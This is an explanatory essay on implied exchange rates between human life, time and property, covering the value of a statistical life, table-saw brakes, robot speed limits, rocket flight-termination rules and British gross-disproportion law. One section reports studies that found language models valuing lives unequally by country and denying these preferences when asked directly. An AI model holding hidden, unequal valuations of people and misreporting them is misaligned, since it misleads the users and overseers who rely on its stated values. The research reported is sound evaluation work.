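Tightening the limit from 3 to 2 prevents one death per billion trips and adds a billion seconds, or about 278,000 hours, to those trips. Tightening it again, from 2 to 1, prevents one more death but adds ten times as much time. If time is valued at $21.80 an hour, a company that chooses a limit of 2 is willing to give up about $6.1 million worth of time to prevent a death, but not $60.6 million.

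The choice of limit therefore implies a range rather than an exact rate, and the official value of a statistical life happens to fall within that range. The company may never have looked at the delays and might have chosen the limit because it matched the record of careful human drivers. The range would still describe what the company gave up and gained, but not its reasons.

### Inconsistent choices

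A rule can also lack a single exchange rate because it is inconsistent. Suppose a company slows its cars near schools, accepting 2 million hours of delay for each death prevented, but rejects a lower speed near cycle lanes that would prevent a death for every 100,000 hours of delay.

The inconsistency leads to avoidable deaths. If the company relaxed the school setting until it expected one more death there, it would save 2 million hours of delay. Adding the same delay near cycle lanes could prevent 20 deaths, saving 19 more lives overall without increasing total delay. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the precautions that prevent the most deaths per hour of delay get used up first. But the company could keep saving lives by shifting delay from schools to cycle lanes until an extra hour prevented as many deaths in one place as in the other.

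The company might refuse because it thinks children deserve more protection than adult cyclists. Some people would find this a good reason to accept more deaths overall. But the company would still be using exchange rates, and would have chosen two different ones on purpose. If the difference was an accident, the company can't defend it this way.

### Exchange rates that nobody wrote

The makers of a trained system could say truthfully that they never gave it a number for human life. But an observer can still infer exchange rates from what the system chooses. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Their method has four steps:

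1. They describe two outcomes, such as different numbers of lives saved in different countries, and ask the model which state of the world it would prefer. It must answer "A" or "B".
2. They repeat the question with the outcomes in the opposite order, so that a habit of picking the first option cancels out.
3. They fit a utility to each outcome, which is a number that measures how strongly the model favours it.
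4. They fit a curve that relates utility to the number of lives, and calculate how many lives in one country have the same utility as one life in another.

The third step uses a Thurstonian model, which allows for answers that vary from one attempt to the next. Each outcome's utility has an average μ and a variance σ², and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) ÷ √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

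where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap of zero into a probability of one half. The curve in the fourth step is

U(N) = a ln N + b

with separate values of a and b for each country. Suppose a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and b is 2.3 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then has the same utility as about ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3.

Mazeika and colleagues found roughly this rate of ten to one in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The model also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States. They note that the model may deny such preferences if asked about them directly. Preferences were generally more coherent in larger models. The largest hardly ever preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, which makes their answers harder to dismiss as random.

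The exchange rate is much less certain than the ranking. In the invented example, if every variance is 1, the model picks one Japanese life over one American life about 95 per cent of the time. If it did so 69 per cent of the time, the gap in utility would be only 0.7 and the exchange rate about two to one. A moderate change in how often the model picks one life over the other can therefore change the implied number of lives fivefold.

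The question is also ambiguous, because the model is asked which state of the world it would prefer but is not told that the people in the other option will die. A model might treat the two options as pieces of news and favour the more surprising one, which would be quite different from being willing to sacrifice ten Americans.

Later tests have found similar inequalities but also reasons for caution. In *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, Arctotherium applied a similar method to race and sex and found only one model that treated everyone roughly equally. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* extends the approach to newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but it ranks prominent people, companies and countries and gives no exchange rates between lives.

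In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's exchange rates stay the same across tasks. They asked five models to compare 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in each of six world regions, out of seven tested. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

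Trhlik and colleagues also conclude that the money value of a life can nearly double with the context, because its exchange rate against sums of $1 million and $100 million varied by a factor of 1.89. This is doubtful because their exchange rate is a ratio of two outcomes' utilities, and doubling it means doubling the dollar value only if utility is proportional to money. For the same reason, their factor of 2.47 is not comparable with the ten American lives in the earlier study. Their more basic finding, that a model's trade-offs depend on its task, does not rely on converting utility into dollars.

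It is also unclear whether the inferred values affect what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models produced better work when an outcome with a higher fitted utility was at stake. The outcomes included saving people of different religions and from different countries. Across 8,400 blind quality comparisons, the main result was null, even though most pairs of outcomes were far apart in utility. An exchange rate inferred from a model's answers may therefore predict little beyond its other answers to similar questions.

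For a trained car, an inspector could avoid this problem by measuring driving instead of answers. The inspector would put the car in a simulator with a safer path and a faster one, hold the difference in risk constant, and increase the delay on the safer path until the car switched to the faster one. That delay divided by the difference in risk is the car's exchange rate between time and risk in that situation. Repeating the test on other streets would show whether the rate varies.

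### A price or a record of choices

The second step of the argument mostly holds. A rule that lets a machine move implies at least a range of exchange rates, although the rates may vary between situations and perhaps nobody chose them. The third step, that such a rate is a price, depends on what critics mean by "price."

A shop's price is an offer to sell to anybody who pays it. No planner offers to kill a pedestrian in exchange for 167 hours of somebody's time, and the pedestrian has put nothing up for sale and receives nothing. Google's table also contains no dollar amounts. Somebody has to multiply the hours by an official value of time to get $3,630.

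The exchange rate also comes from very small risks. At 500,000 hours per death, a car that could save its passenger two hours would accept a risk of at most four in a million. The formula implies that the car would kill someone for certain to avoid a delay of more than 500,000 hours (57 years), but no journey could involve such a delay. When risks are very small, the ratio only describes what someone did. A person who drives to a shop for ice cream also accepts a tiny risk of killing somebody, but few people would infer from this that the driver knows how many ice creams a life is worth.

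This defence is weaker for a fleet. A company whose cars save 5 million hours a year at that rate should expect to cause ten deaths a year, and unlike the person buying ice cream, it can calculate this in advance. Whether accepting the trade would wrong anyone is a separate moral question. But once the company has worked out the rate and kept it, it has chosen that rate as a policy, and the people who share the road with its cars can reasonably ask it to explain the choice.

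## What the official value of a statistical life measures

Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying on the roads next year, and a new safety measure would remove that risk. The measure would prevent one expected death. If each person would pay $142 for it, together they would pay $14.2 million. That total is the value of a statistical life (VSL) for 2025 in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). It adds up what each person would pay for a very small reduction in their own risk of death, and none of them has been asked to price a life.

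For one person, the calculation is the payment divided by the reduction in risk, or $142 ÷ 0.00001. Economists also express it as the rate at which a person trades wealth for a better chance of survival:

VSL = [U(w) − V(w)] ÷ [p × U′(w) + (1 − p) × V′(w)]

- w is the person's wealth, and p is their probability of surviving the year.
- U(w) is how well off they are if they live with that wealth.
- V(w) is what it is worth to them to leave that wealth to their heirs if they die.
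- U′(w) and V′(w) are what one extra dollar is worth to them in each case.

The numerator is what the person gains by living rather than dying, and the denominator is what a dollar is worth to them, averaged over the chances that they live or die. The formula implies that richer people will pay more for safety, because a dollar matters less to them. It also implies that people in greater danger will pay more for each unit of safety, provided money matters less to them after death than before.

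### From lost earnings to willingness to pay

According to the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016), analysts in the 1960s and 1970s valued saving a life by the victim's expected earnings. This method measures what the economy loses when someone dies, so it gives almost no value to the life of a retired person or of a parent who looks after children without pay. It also ignores how much people want to go on living.

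Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, describes how economists came to replace it. In 1963 Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot, finished a dissertation on the value of saving lives that used hazard pay as one example. A military pilot, whose choice was only about risk, received about $2,280 a year for accepting an extra risk of death of between 2.3 and 4.6 in 1,000. Dividing the pay by the risk gives between $491,000 and $983,000 per death, but Carlson did not do this calculation.

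Five years later, Carlson's supervisor, the economist Thomas Schelling, connected such choices to public policy in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968), which introduced the term "value of statistical life". As Banzhaf recounts, Schelling asked what it is worth to make death less likely, and to whom, rather than what a human life is worth. He answered that it is worth something to the people who may die, so their own willingness to pay should count. Governments could then value a safer road without deciding what any particular driver's life was worth.

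The term "value of a statistical life" has caused confusion because many people take "value" to mean a person's worth. The economist Trudy Ann Cameron has proposed dropping the term and speaking instead of people's willingness to swap money for reductions in "microrisks".

### Wages and surveys

People rarely buy a reduction in risk on its own, so economists must infer what they would pay for one. American agencies rely mainly on wages. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one kills an extra 1 in 10,000 workers and pays $1,420 more each year. Workers who take the more dangerous job accept the added risk for $14.2 million per expected death.

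The method's main weakness is that real jobs always differ in more than their danger. A dangerous job may also be dirty, lonely or badly located, so researchers have to separate the pay for danger from the pay for everything else. They also have to assume that workers know the risks. A roofer who underestimates the chance of a fatal fall will accept too little extra pay, which makes the estimate too low.

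The official value depends heavily on which studies are included. In 2013 the US Department of Transportation identified 15 wage studies that used a complete count of fatal injuries at work, and averaged nine of them to get $9.14 million in 2012 dollars. It left out two, with estimates of $21.65 million and $36.17 million, because it considered them implausibly high. Including them would have raised the average to about $12.7 million. The department may well have been right to exclude them, and the researcher behind one of them acknowledged that his estimate was very high, but the department's view of what was plausible partly determined the result.

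The alternative is to ask people in a survey what they would pay for a given reduction in risk. Researchers can then describe the risk exactly and hold everything else constant. But respondents spend no real money, and their answers often fail to rise in proportion to the risk. Someone might offer $100 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 but only $150 to remove a risk five times as large. The first answer implies a VSL of $10 million and the second $3 million, and researchers can't tell from the survey which is right.

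### The American and British figures

The department first set a value in 1993, at $2.5 million, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008). By 2011, as USDOT announced at the time, the figure had reached $6.2 million. The US Department of Transportation gives these values for later years:

| Base year | Value of a statistical life |
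|---|---|
| 2012 | $9.1 million |
| 2015 | $9.6 million |
| 2018 | $10.5 million |
| 2021 | $11.8 million |
| 2023 | $13.2 million |
| 2025 | $14.2 million |

The official value rose by almost half between 2011 and 2012, mostly because the department switched to newer wage studies. Since then, the department has kept the same method and adjusted the figure for changes in prices and real incomes.

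Britain uses a much lower figure, called the value of a prevented fatality. In 2019 it was about £1.8 million, or roughly $2.3 million at that year's exchange rate, while the American figure was $10.9 million. Americans earn more on average, but far less than five times as much, so most of the gap must come from differences in method. British officials use surveys to estimate the part of their figure that reflects willingness to pay, and TRL's *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road* reports that the overall method dates from the 1990s and needs updating. A study described by the news site The London Economic called the British figure invalid and proposed £8.59 million instead.

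The British figure still includes lost earnings. In the Department for Transport's *Valuation of road accidents and casualties*, lost output makes up about a third of the value of preventing the fatal accidents of 2012, and "human costs" most of the rest. Transport Scotland explains that human costs cover pain, grief and the lost enjoyment of life beyond the goods and services a person would have consumed. Excluding consumption presumably prevents analysts from counting the same loss twice, since a person's earnings pay for what they consume.

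A company's decisions about safety spending would therefore depend on which figure it used. For example, a sensor that prevented one death for every $5 million spent would be worth fitting under the 2019 American figure but not under the British one.

### One value for rich and poor, young and old

Willingness to pay rises with income. The income elasticity of the VSL is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1 per cent. The US Department of Transportation cites one estimate of about 1.0 and another of 0.5 to 0.6. At an elasticity of 0.55, a person with twice the average income would have a VSL about 46 per cent above the average, and at 1.0 it would be twice the average.

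The department nevertheless applies one national value to everybody, whatever their age or income. It says that its rules usually affect a broad cross-section of people, and mentions "other policy reasons" without listing them. One good reason is that if agencies used each person's own figure, the same guard rail would be worth more on a road through a rich suburb than on one through a poor town. A car programmed with individual figures would leave a wealthy cyclist more room than a poor one. A single value gives both cyclists equal protection, although it comes from choices that people make with unequal incomes.

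Attempts to vary the value by age have failed twice in the United States. In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency used a lower value for elderly people, who have fewer years left to live, but dropped it after a public outcry. In 2026 the agency stopped putting any money value on some deaths.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates goods such as toys and window blinds, tried the opposite in its guidance of 18 April 2024, doubling the value for people under 18 to about $26 million. The final guidance used the doubled value only in sensitivity analysis, which checks how far a result depends on its assumptions. A rule on cots that cost $20 million for each infant death it prevented would fail a cost-benefit test at $13 million per death but pass at $26 million.

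The commission withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) gives several reasons:

- **Thin evidence:** the doubling rested on only four surveys, half of them outside the United States. They concerned deaths from illnesses such as cancer, and none concerned dangerous products. Some of the differences between children and adults were not statistically significant.
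- **A cliff at 18:** the value of protecting a person would have halved on their 18th birthday, while infants and teenagers would have had the same value. The guidance also did not define clearly who counted as a child.
- **Inconsistency:** other federal agencies use one value for all ages. The commission had argued in 2024 that, as an independent agency, it did not have to follow White House guidelines, but now held that it did.
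- **Risk in court:** judges had recently struck down one of its rules partly because of mistakes in the cost-benefit analysis, and a disputed multiplier would have made later rules easier to attack.
- **Appearance of bias:** a higher value makes any rule that protects children look better, so the public might suspect the commission of inflating the benefits.

The most convincing reason is the weakness of the evidence. Lisa Robinson, who co-wrote the research behind the doubling, had told the commission that the size of any difference between children and adults was uncertain. The argument for consistency with other agencies is weaker, because those agencies could all be undervaluing children. A single value avoids a sudden drop at a cutoff age, but it counts a 5-year-old and an 85-year-old the same, which many people would also dispute. The commission noted that it can still give priority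 to rules that protect children, and that Congress has sometimes let it make such rules without a cost-benefit test.

### Why the figure does not apply to large risks

The VSL of $14.2 million is estimated from small risks of death, and it does not mean that anybody may kill a person who receives that sum. The US Department of Transportation warns against using a constant value for much larger risks. A constant value works only if people will pay twice as much to remove twice the risk, which stops being true once the payment takes up a large part of their income.

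An invented example shows how quickly the figure breaks down. A woman has $1 million and does not care what happens to her money after she dies. Her welfare while she is alive is w^(1/14.2), an exponent chosen so that her VSL for tiny risks is $14.2 million. If r is the chance of death, the most she would pay to remove it is

w × [1 − (1 − r)^14.2]

and the least she would accept to face it is

w × [(1 − r)^−14.2 − 1]

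| Chance of death | Most she would pay to remove it | Least she would accept to face it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $142 | $142 |
| 1 in 100 | $133,000 | $153,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $776,000 | $3.5 million |
| 1 in 2 | Just under $1 million | $18.8 billion |
| Certain | $1 million | No sum is enough |

For the smallest risk, the amount she would pay to avoid it equals the compensation she would demand to accept it. As the risk grows, her wealth caps what she can pay, while the compensation she would demand rises without limit. When death is certain, neither amount is related to the $14.2 million figure.

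The figure is not a limit on rescue costs either. If a miner is trapped underground, few people would want the rescuers to stop once they had spent $14.2 million. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* treats rescuing the miner as a separate problem from investing in safety, partly because a rescue is an important symbol of public commitment to preserving life. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Health and wellbeing approaches* (2026) likewise says the British figure is not the value of an identified person's life.

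### Identified and statistical lives

The miner's life is an identified life because everyone knows who is in danger. A statistical life is the life of whoever will die when a small risk is spread over many people. Schelling compared a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas with a hospital system where slightly more patients will die unless the state raises a tax. Coins sent for the girl would swamp the post office, but hardly anyone would give money for the hospitals.

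The English philosopher and economist John Broome argued that this difference in knowledge should not affect the value of a life. *Trying to Value a Life* (Broome, 1978) starts from a common justification of cost-benefit analysis, that the people who gain from a project could compensate those who lose and still be better off. No finite sum can compensate a person for immediate death, because the dead cannot use money. By this test, a project that is certain to kill somebody has an infinite cost. The economist E. J. Mishan had tried to avoid this result by asking people what they would accept as compensation for a small risk of death, since that sum is finite.

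Broome replied with a series of cases:

- A computer has put the names of the people who will die into a sealed box. If officials open the box, the cost becomes infinite and they must reject the project. If they leave it shut, they can approve it.
- One project will kill a known person, and another will kill a thousand unknown people. On Mishan's method, the second project is better.
- People may demand nothing for a risk as small as 1 in 10 million. A government could then kill five people at random in a country of 50 million and count the cost as zero.

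In each case, Broome argued, particular people will die, and the government is taking advantage of their not knowing it. He thought the right valuation is the one people would give once they knew the outcome. He concluded that money is an inadequate measure of life and death, not that life is infinitely valuable. Similarly, if no number of roses could compensate someone for a rainy day, roses would be a poor measure of a fine day's value, but the fine day would not be infinitely valuable.

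Broome's second case is a weaker objection to official practice than to Mishan's theory. An agency that counts every expected death at $14.2 million, whether or not it knows the victim's name, would prefer the project that kills one person. The absurd result comes from using an infinite value for the known victim and a finite one for unknown victims.

A defender of the VSL can also point out that most safety spending prevents deaths, and that knowing who will be saved then lowers the value placed on saving them instead of raising it. If officials knew that the woman in the example was the one person whom a new crash barrier would save, she could pay at most $1 million for it. If she were one of 100,000 similar people who did not know whom it would save, they would together pay $14.2 million. Valuing safety measures only after everyone knew the outcome would therefore justify much less spending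 on them. Broome could answer that this only confirms that money is a bad measure, but officials with a limited budget still have to choose between barriers.

The sealed box is harder to answer because the officials could find out who will die and choose not to. On an ordinary road, nobody can find out who will die next year, so the argument from prior consent applies, at least where people share the risks and benefits fairly evenly. Broome thought this difference did not matter, since a particular person dies either way. He argues persuasively that an unknown victim matters as much as a known one, but that does not rule out people having fairly accepted the risk beforehand.

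### From the design stage to the road

When engineers design a machine, the lives at stake are usually statistical. Suppose fitting a better sensor to 200,000 cars would cost $60 a car and prevent one death over the cars' lifetimes. That is $12 million per death prevented, so the sensor is worth fitting by the American figure. Nobody knows whose life it will save, and each road user's risk falls only slightly. Economists developed the VSL for this kind of decision.

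A child who falls into the road in front of one of those cars is both identified and in great danger. A cyclist whom the car is about to overtake is also identified, because its cameras can see her, but the risk to her may be only 1 in 10 million. If identification alone made a life count for far more, the car could hardly ever pass a cyclist. The probability of harm is therefore a better guide for software than whether the car can see someone.

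Goodall, the engineer who proposed risk management for driverless cars, bases his suggestion on probability. He warns against applying the VSL where death is fairly certain, and suggests that the value of a life should rise exponentially, rather than stay constant, as death becomes more likely. He does not give a formula. One possibility is to multiply $14.2 million by e^(5p), where p is the person's chance of death:

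| Chance of death | Value per expected death |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $14.2 million |
| 1 in 100 | $14.9 million |
| 1 in 2 | $173 million |
| 9 in 10 | $1.28 billion |

Under this rule, the car could still pass cyclists at a normal distance, but it would accept enormous costs to avoid hitting a child who would probably die, much as people spend heavily to rescue trapped miners.

It is less clear why the value should rise. The compensation in the woman's example also rises steeply, but Broome's later lecture, *How to value a person's life*, attributes this to her falling chance of spending the money. The more likely she is to die, the less likely she is to spend it, so she demands more. He concludes that compensation is a bad measure of the value of risk. If he is right, her demands do not show that each percentage point of risk becomes worse for her as the danger grows. Goodall's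 proposal would then need another justification, such as a public commitment to rescue or the unfairness of putting so much risk on one person.

The proposal also causes trouble when several people are in danger. Suppose a car has three paths (the figures are invented):

- Path A gives one person a 1-in-2 chance of death, so the expected number of deaths is 0.5.
- Path B gives ten people a 1-in-10 chance each, so the expected number of deaths is 1.
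- Path C endangers nobody but destroys cargo worth $50 million.

With the rising value, path A has a penalty of about $86 million and path B about $23 million. If A and B were the only paths, the planner would choose B, although it leads to twice as many expected deaths. Engineers could try to prevent this by using the rising value only to compare people with property, and using expected deaths to compare people with each other. The planner would then rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, so it could not put the three paths in order.

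A simpler design would use one much higher value of life for everyone once any person's chance of death passed a set threshold. At $1.4 billion per expected death, the planner would rank C above A and A above B, and would sacrifice the cargo. The engineers would have to choose the threshold carefully, because the value of a life would jump a hundredfold there, far more than it did at age 18 before the product-safety commission removed that jump.

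## Human safety against damage to equipment

A machine should wreck itself, or the thing it is working on, if doing so can save a person. Isaac Asimov built this priority into his fictional laws of robotics. Under his third law, a robot must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with human safety or human orders. German law likewise puts human life above property, and the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues excludes property damage entirely, on the ground that personal injury "must be clearly prioritized". Its harm formula therefore treats a path that ends in a hedge the same as one that ends in an electricity substation, if both pose the same risk to people.

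The rule is easy to apply when injury is likely, but harder when a tiny risk of injury must be weighed against a large and certain loss. Suppose a factory oven holds $1 million worth of aircraft parts, and shutting it down would ruin them. A sensor detects a one-in-a-billion chance that somebody's hand is in the door. If safety has absolute priority, the oven must shut down, and $1 million is lost to avoid that chance of injury. At that rate, preventing one injury would cost more than the world produces in several years. Engineers who build machines designed to accept damage to themselves or their work to protect people have had to decide how much loss a given risk justifies.

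### A saw that destroys its own blade

A table saw has a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes the wood into it. The American company SawStop sells one that damages its own parts to protect the user's fingers. SawStop's *Our Patented Active Injury Mitigation (AIM) SAFETY TECHNOLOGY* explains that the saw runs a small electrical signal through the blade. Skin conducts electricity, so a touch changes the signal. An aluminium brake then springs into the blade and stops it, the motor loses power, and the blade's momentum carries it below the table, all in less than 5 milliseconds. Afterwards, the user has to replace the brake cartridge and often the blade.

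The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) proposed that every new table saw in the United States should cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a probe that approaches at 1 metre per second. The limit is based on the depth at which a cut finger begins to need more than simple treatment, about 4 millimetres including the outer skin. In the commission's tests, a SawStop saw cut between 1.5 and 2.8 millimetres deep.

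Each activation costs $95 for the cartridge and $30 to $90 for the blade, or at most $185. CPSC put the average cost of a blade injury at about $80,650. Pain and suffering, which it valued from jury awards, made up 69 per cent of this, and medical bills and lost work made up the rest. Destroying the parts is worthwhile if it prevents one average injury in about every 436 activations.

The real rate is probably much better. Cartridge sales suggest that a SawStop saw activates about once in nine years of use. The regulator's figures of 49,176 treated injuries a year and about 8.2 million saws imply that an ordinary saw causes a treated injury about once in 167 years. If SawStop's customers are typical, roughly one activation in 19 prevents such an injury, and the others are false alarms or touches too slight to need a doctor. The estimate would change if these customers use their saws unusually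 often, but even if it were wrong by a factor of 20, sacrificing the equipment would still be worthwhile.

False alarms could also indirectly put more fingers at risk. Aluminium and very wet wood conduct enough electricity to trigger the brake, so the saw has a bypass mode that turns the protection off until the user restarts the saw. Some users may choose the bypass when they don't need it, and a brake that activated too readily could encourage this habit.

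The larger expense is building the system into every saw. The table gives CPSC's estimates over a saw's life, assuming the system prevents 90 per cent of the cost of injuries. The cost column includes manufacturing, replacement parts and the loss to people who don't buy a saw because of the higher price.

| Type of saw | Injury costs prevented | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bench saw (small and portable) | $3,153 | $338 to $1,210 |
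| Contractor saw | $5,175 | $531 to $1,376 |
| Cabinet saw (large and stationary) | $11,579 | $576 to $1,276 |

The regulator announced a net benefit of $1.28 to $2.32 billion a year. That range is based on preventing every injury, although elsewhere the analysis assumes that only 90 per cent would be prevented. Correcting this lowers the range to about $1.1 to $2.1 billion, which is still a large gain.

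The estimate depends more on whether ordinary blade guards already work. American voluntary standards have required an improved guard since 2010, and the Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC’s Proposed Table Saw Rule* argues that such standards are making saws safer. The regulator's study of injuries in 2017 gives this some support, since saws without the improved guard had about seven times the injury risk. If the guard caused that difference, it would already prevent many of the injuries the rule was meant to address. But buyers of newer saws may be more careful, and the national injury rate did not fall significantly between 2010 and 2021, even as the new guards spread. Many users also take the guard off. The evidence favours the regulator, though less decisively than its totals suggest.

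The trade group also warned that saw prices would more than double and that some makers might leave the market. The National Consumers League, which supported the rule, counted about 4,000 amputations a year, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*. CPSC nevertheless abandoned the proposal in August 2025. Under new leadership, it objected in its *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings* to rules that impose unnecessary costs, restrict consumer choice or reduce competition. The formal withdrawal took effect on 29 September 2025, and the notice in the Federal Register (2025) contains no new cost-benefit analysis.

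The concern about competition has some merit. People connected with SawStop had petitioned for the rule in 2003, and the company had used its patents to keep a rival saw by Bosch out of the country. The Bosch saw's $100 cartridge could be used twice, and its brake didn't damage the blade. Felder, another manufacturer, sells a saw that detects a hand before it touches the blade and uses electromagnets to pull the blade down. Better engineering can therefore reduce damage to the saw as well as injury to the user.

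### Robots that stop when a person comes near

Stopping an industrial robot for a person usually interrupts its work without damaging it. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. The new edition describes two main ways for a robot to share space with people. It can keep its distance by slowing or stopping as someone approaches, or it can touch people as long as the contact is gentle enough.

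A robot that keeps its distance has to assume how fast the person might move. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give a standard formula for the robot's highest permitted speed:

v = √(h² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − h

Here h is the person's assumed speed towards the robot (1.6 metres per second in the experiments), a is the robot's braking rate (2.5 metres per second squared), T is its reaction time (0.15 seconds), d is the current distance between them, and C is the distance the robot must always keep (25 centimetres). With these values, the robot may move at 1.4 metres per second when the person is 2 metres away, but only at 0.57 metres per second when the person is 1 metre away. At half a metre it must practically stop, even if the person is standing still, because the formula assumes they are walking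 towards it.

Caution of this kind can greatly reduce how much work a robot does. Parma and colleagues compared controllers by simulating a robot doing the same job beside the same recorded human movements for 15,000 seconds, or just over four hours. A conventional controller completed 41 laps of the task. A controller that also used the person's acceleration to predict the closest approach completed 789 laps and reached 93 per cent of the planned points along its path. Another predictive controller completed 994 laps but reached only 63 per cent of those points, because it kept swerving away and sometimes entered the worker's space.

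Most of the lost production in this test came from poor prediction rather than from protecting the worker. The gain may be smaller in factories where people approach less often. The two designs were also not quite equally safe. In part of a real test, the robot was still moving towards the person when the predicted distance had fallen below the limit. It then slowed or reversed, but its motors could not do so instantly. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger safety margin, which would reduce the production gain.

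The standard limits force and pressure for robots that may touch people. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists three of the force limits from an earlier technical specification: 65 newtons for the face, and 140 newtons (about the weight of 14 kilograms) for the chest and for the hands and fingers. The 2025 standard keeps the earlier limits for 29 regions of the body in an advisory annex and requires companies to measure the forces in contact applications.

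A force limit also restricts speed. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) gives the most energy that a collision may transfer as

E = f² ÷ 2k

where f is the force limit and k is the stiffness of that part of the body. If the moving part of the robot has an effective mass of 10 kilograms and its maker applies these limits to every contact, the arm may reach about 0.68 metres per second near a hand but only 0.31 near a chest. The force limit is the same for both, but a hand is much lighter and moves away more easily.

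The limits are based on when contact begins to hurt, and forces at that level are not expected to cause injury. The standard therefore slows production to spare workers pain, a stricter aim than preventing injury. The research review *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes newer experiments that distinguish the start of pain from the most pain a person can tolerate. Better measurements would show where those points lie, but someone would still have to decide how much discomfort is acceptable for the sake of faster production.

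### Rockets and drones that people destroy on purpose

A rocket that leaves its course can threaten a town far from the launch site. The Federal Aviation Administration defines a flight safety system as one that limits the danger by ending the flight in a controlled way, if necessary by breaking up the rocket. An American launch company must decide beforehand which conditions will trigger the system.

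eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, sets these limits for each launch:

| Who or what is at risk | Limit |
|---|---|
| The public as a whole | 1 expected casualty in 10,000 launches |
| Any one member of the public | A 1-in-1,000,000 chance of becoming a casualty |
| Any one person working nearby on other operations | A 1-in-100,000 chance of becoming a casualty |
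| A critical asset | A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing its function |
| A critical payload | A 1-in-10,000 chance of losing its function |

The limits for the public exclude people in aircraft, whom the regulations cover separately. None of the limits depends on the price of the rocket, so a company may not expose the public to more danger because it has an expensive satellite on board.

The company must also end a flight that can no longer achieve anything useful if continuing would increase the danger on the ground. This costs the company little because the rocket has already failed. It loses more when it must destroy a rocket that has crossed a safety limit but might still recover. Suppose a $100 million rocket has a one-in-ten chance of recovering, and letting it continue would cause 0.01 expected casualties. Destroying it would cost $10 million on average, or $1 billion per casualty prevented.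 Even if every casualty were a death, this would be about 70 times the American value of a statistical life.

Destroying a rocket does not always make people safer, because the debris has to land somewhere. The regulations therefore require safety limits designed to avoid an abort that would put the public at greater total risk than letting the rocket fly on. Near the end of the flight, the company need not abort a rocket that can still complete a useful mission if an abort would no longer reduce the danger of a serious accident.

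The drone that loses power over a town presents the same choice on a smaller scale. Suppose it is worth $20,000, and landing in the car park carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing somebody. Ditching it in the river then costs $20 million per expected death avoided. A planner that used the American value of $14.2 million would land in the car park, while one that put people before property would choose the river. Most people would probably choose the river too, because landing in the car park puts people there at risk for the benefit of the drone's owner.

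### The British test of gross disproportion

British law has a test for such cases that favours safety without giving it absolute priority. It comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Board had a duty to make the road secure unless this was not reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal held that "reasonably practicable" means less than "physically possible", and that a court must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it. The Board could refuse a precaution only if it showed that this sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. It lost because it had not shown this.

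The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires British employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Under this test, a company must fit a safety guard even if it costs slightly more than its benefits are worth, although an ordinary cost-benefit test would let the company refuse.

Analysts often express the test with a disproportion factor:

most the company must spend = deaths prevented × value per prevented death × factor

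British law sets no single factor. Evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s used factors of up to 3 for workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks.

A guard that cuts the power when somebody opens a machine's access door can prevent injuries. Occupational Health & Safety's *Company Fined After Poorly Guarded Planer Partially Severs Worker's Fingers* (2026) describes a British wood planer whose doors lacked such guards, which left the moving blades within a worker's reach. In an invented example, a guard that removes a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a death for 20 years prevents 0.002 expected deaths, which is worth £3,600 at the 2019 British value of £1.8 million per prevented death.

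| Disproportion factor | Most the company must spend |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary cost-benefit test) | £3,600 |
| 3 | £10,800 |
| 10 | £36,000 |

If the guard costs £8,000, the company could refuse it under an ordinary test but must fit it at a factor of 3. Damage to equipment counts as part of the sacrifice. If the guard also causes one false stop a year, and each stop ruins a £500 part, the damage adds £10,000 over 20 years. The company could then refuse the guard, at a total of £18,000, under a factor of 3 but not under a factor of 10. If an engineer reduced the false stops to one every four years, the total would fall to £10,500, and the company would have to fit the guard at either factor. A real assessment would also count severed fingers and other injuries, which would strengthen the case for the guard.

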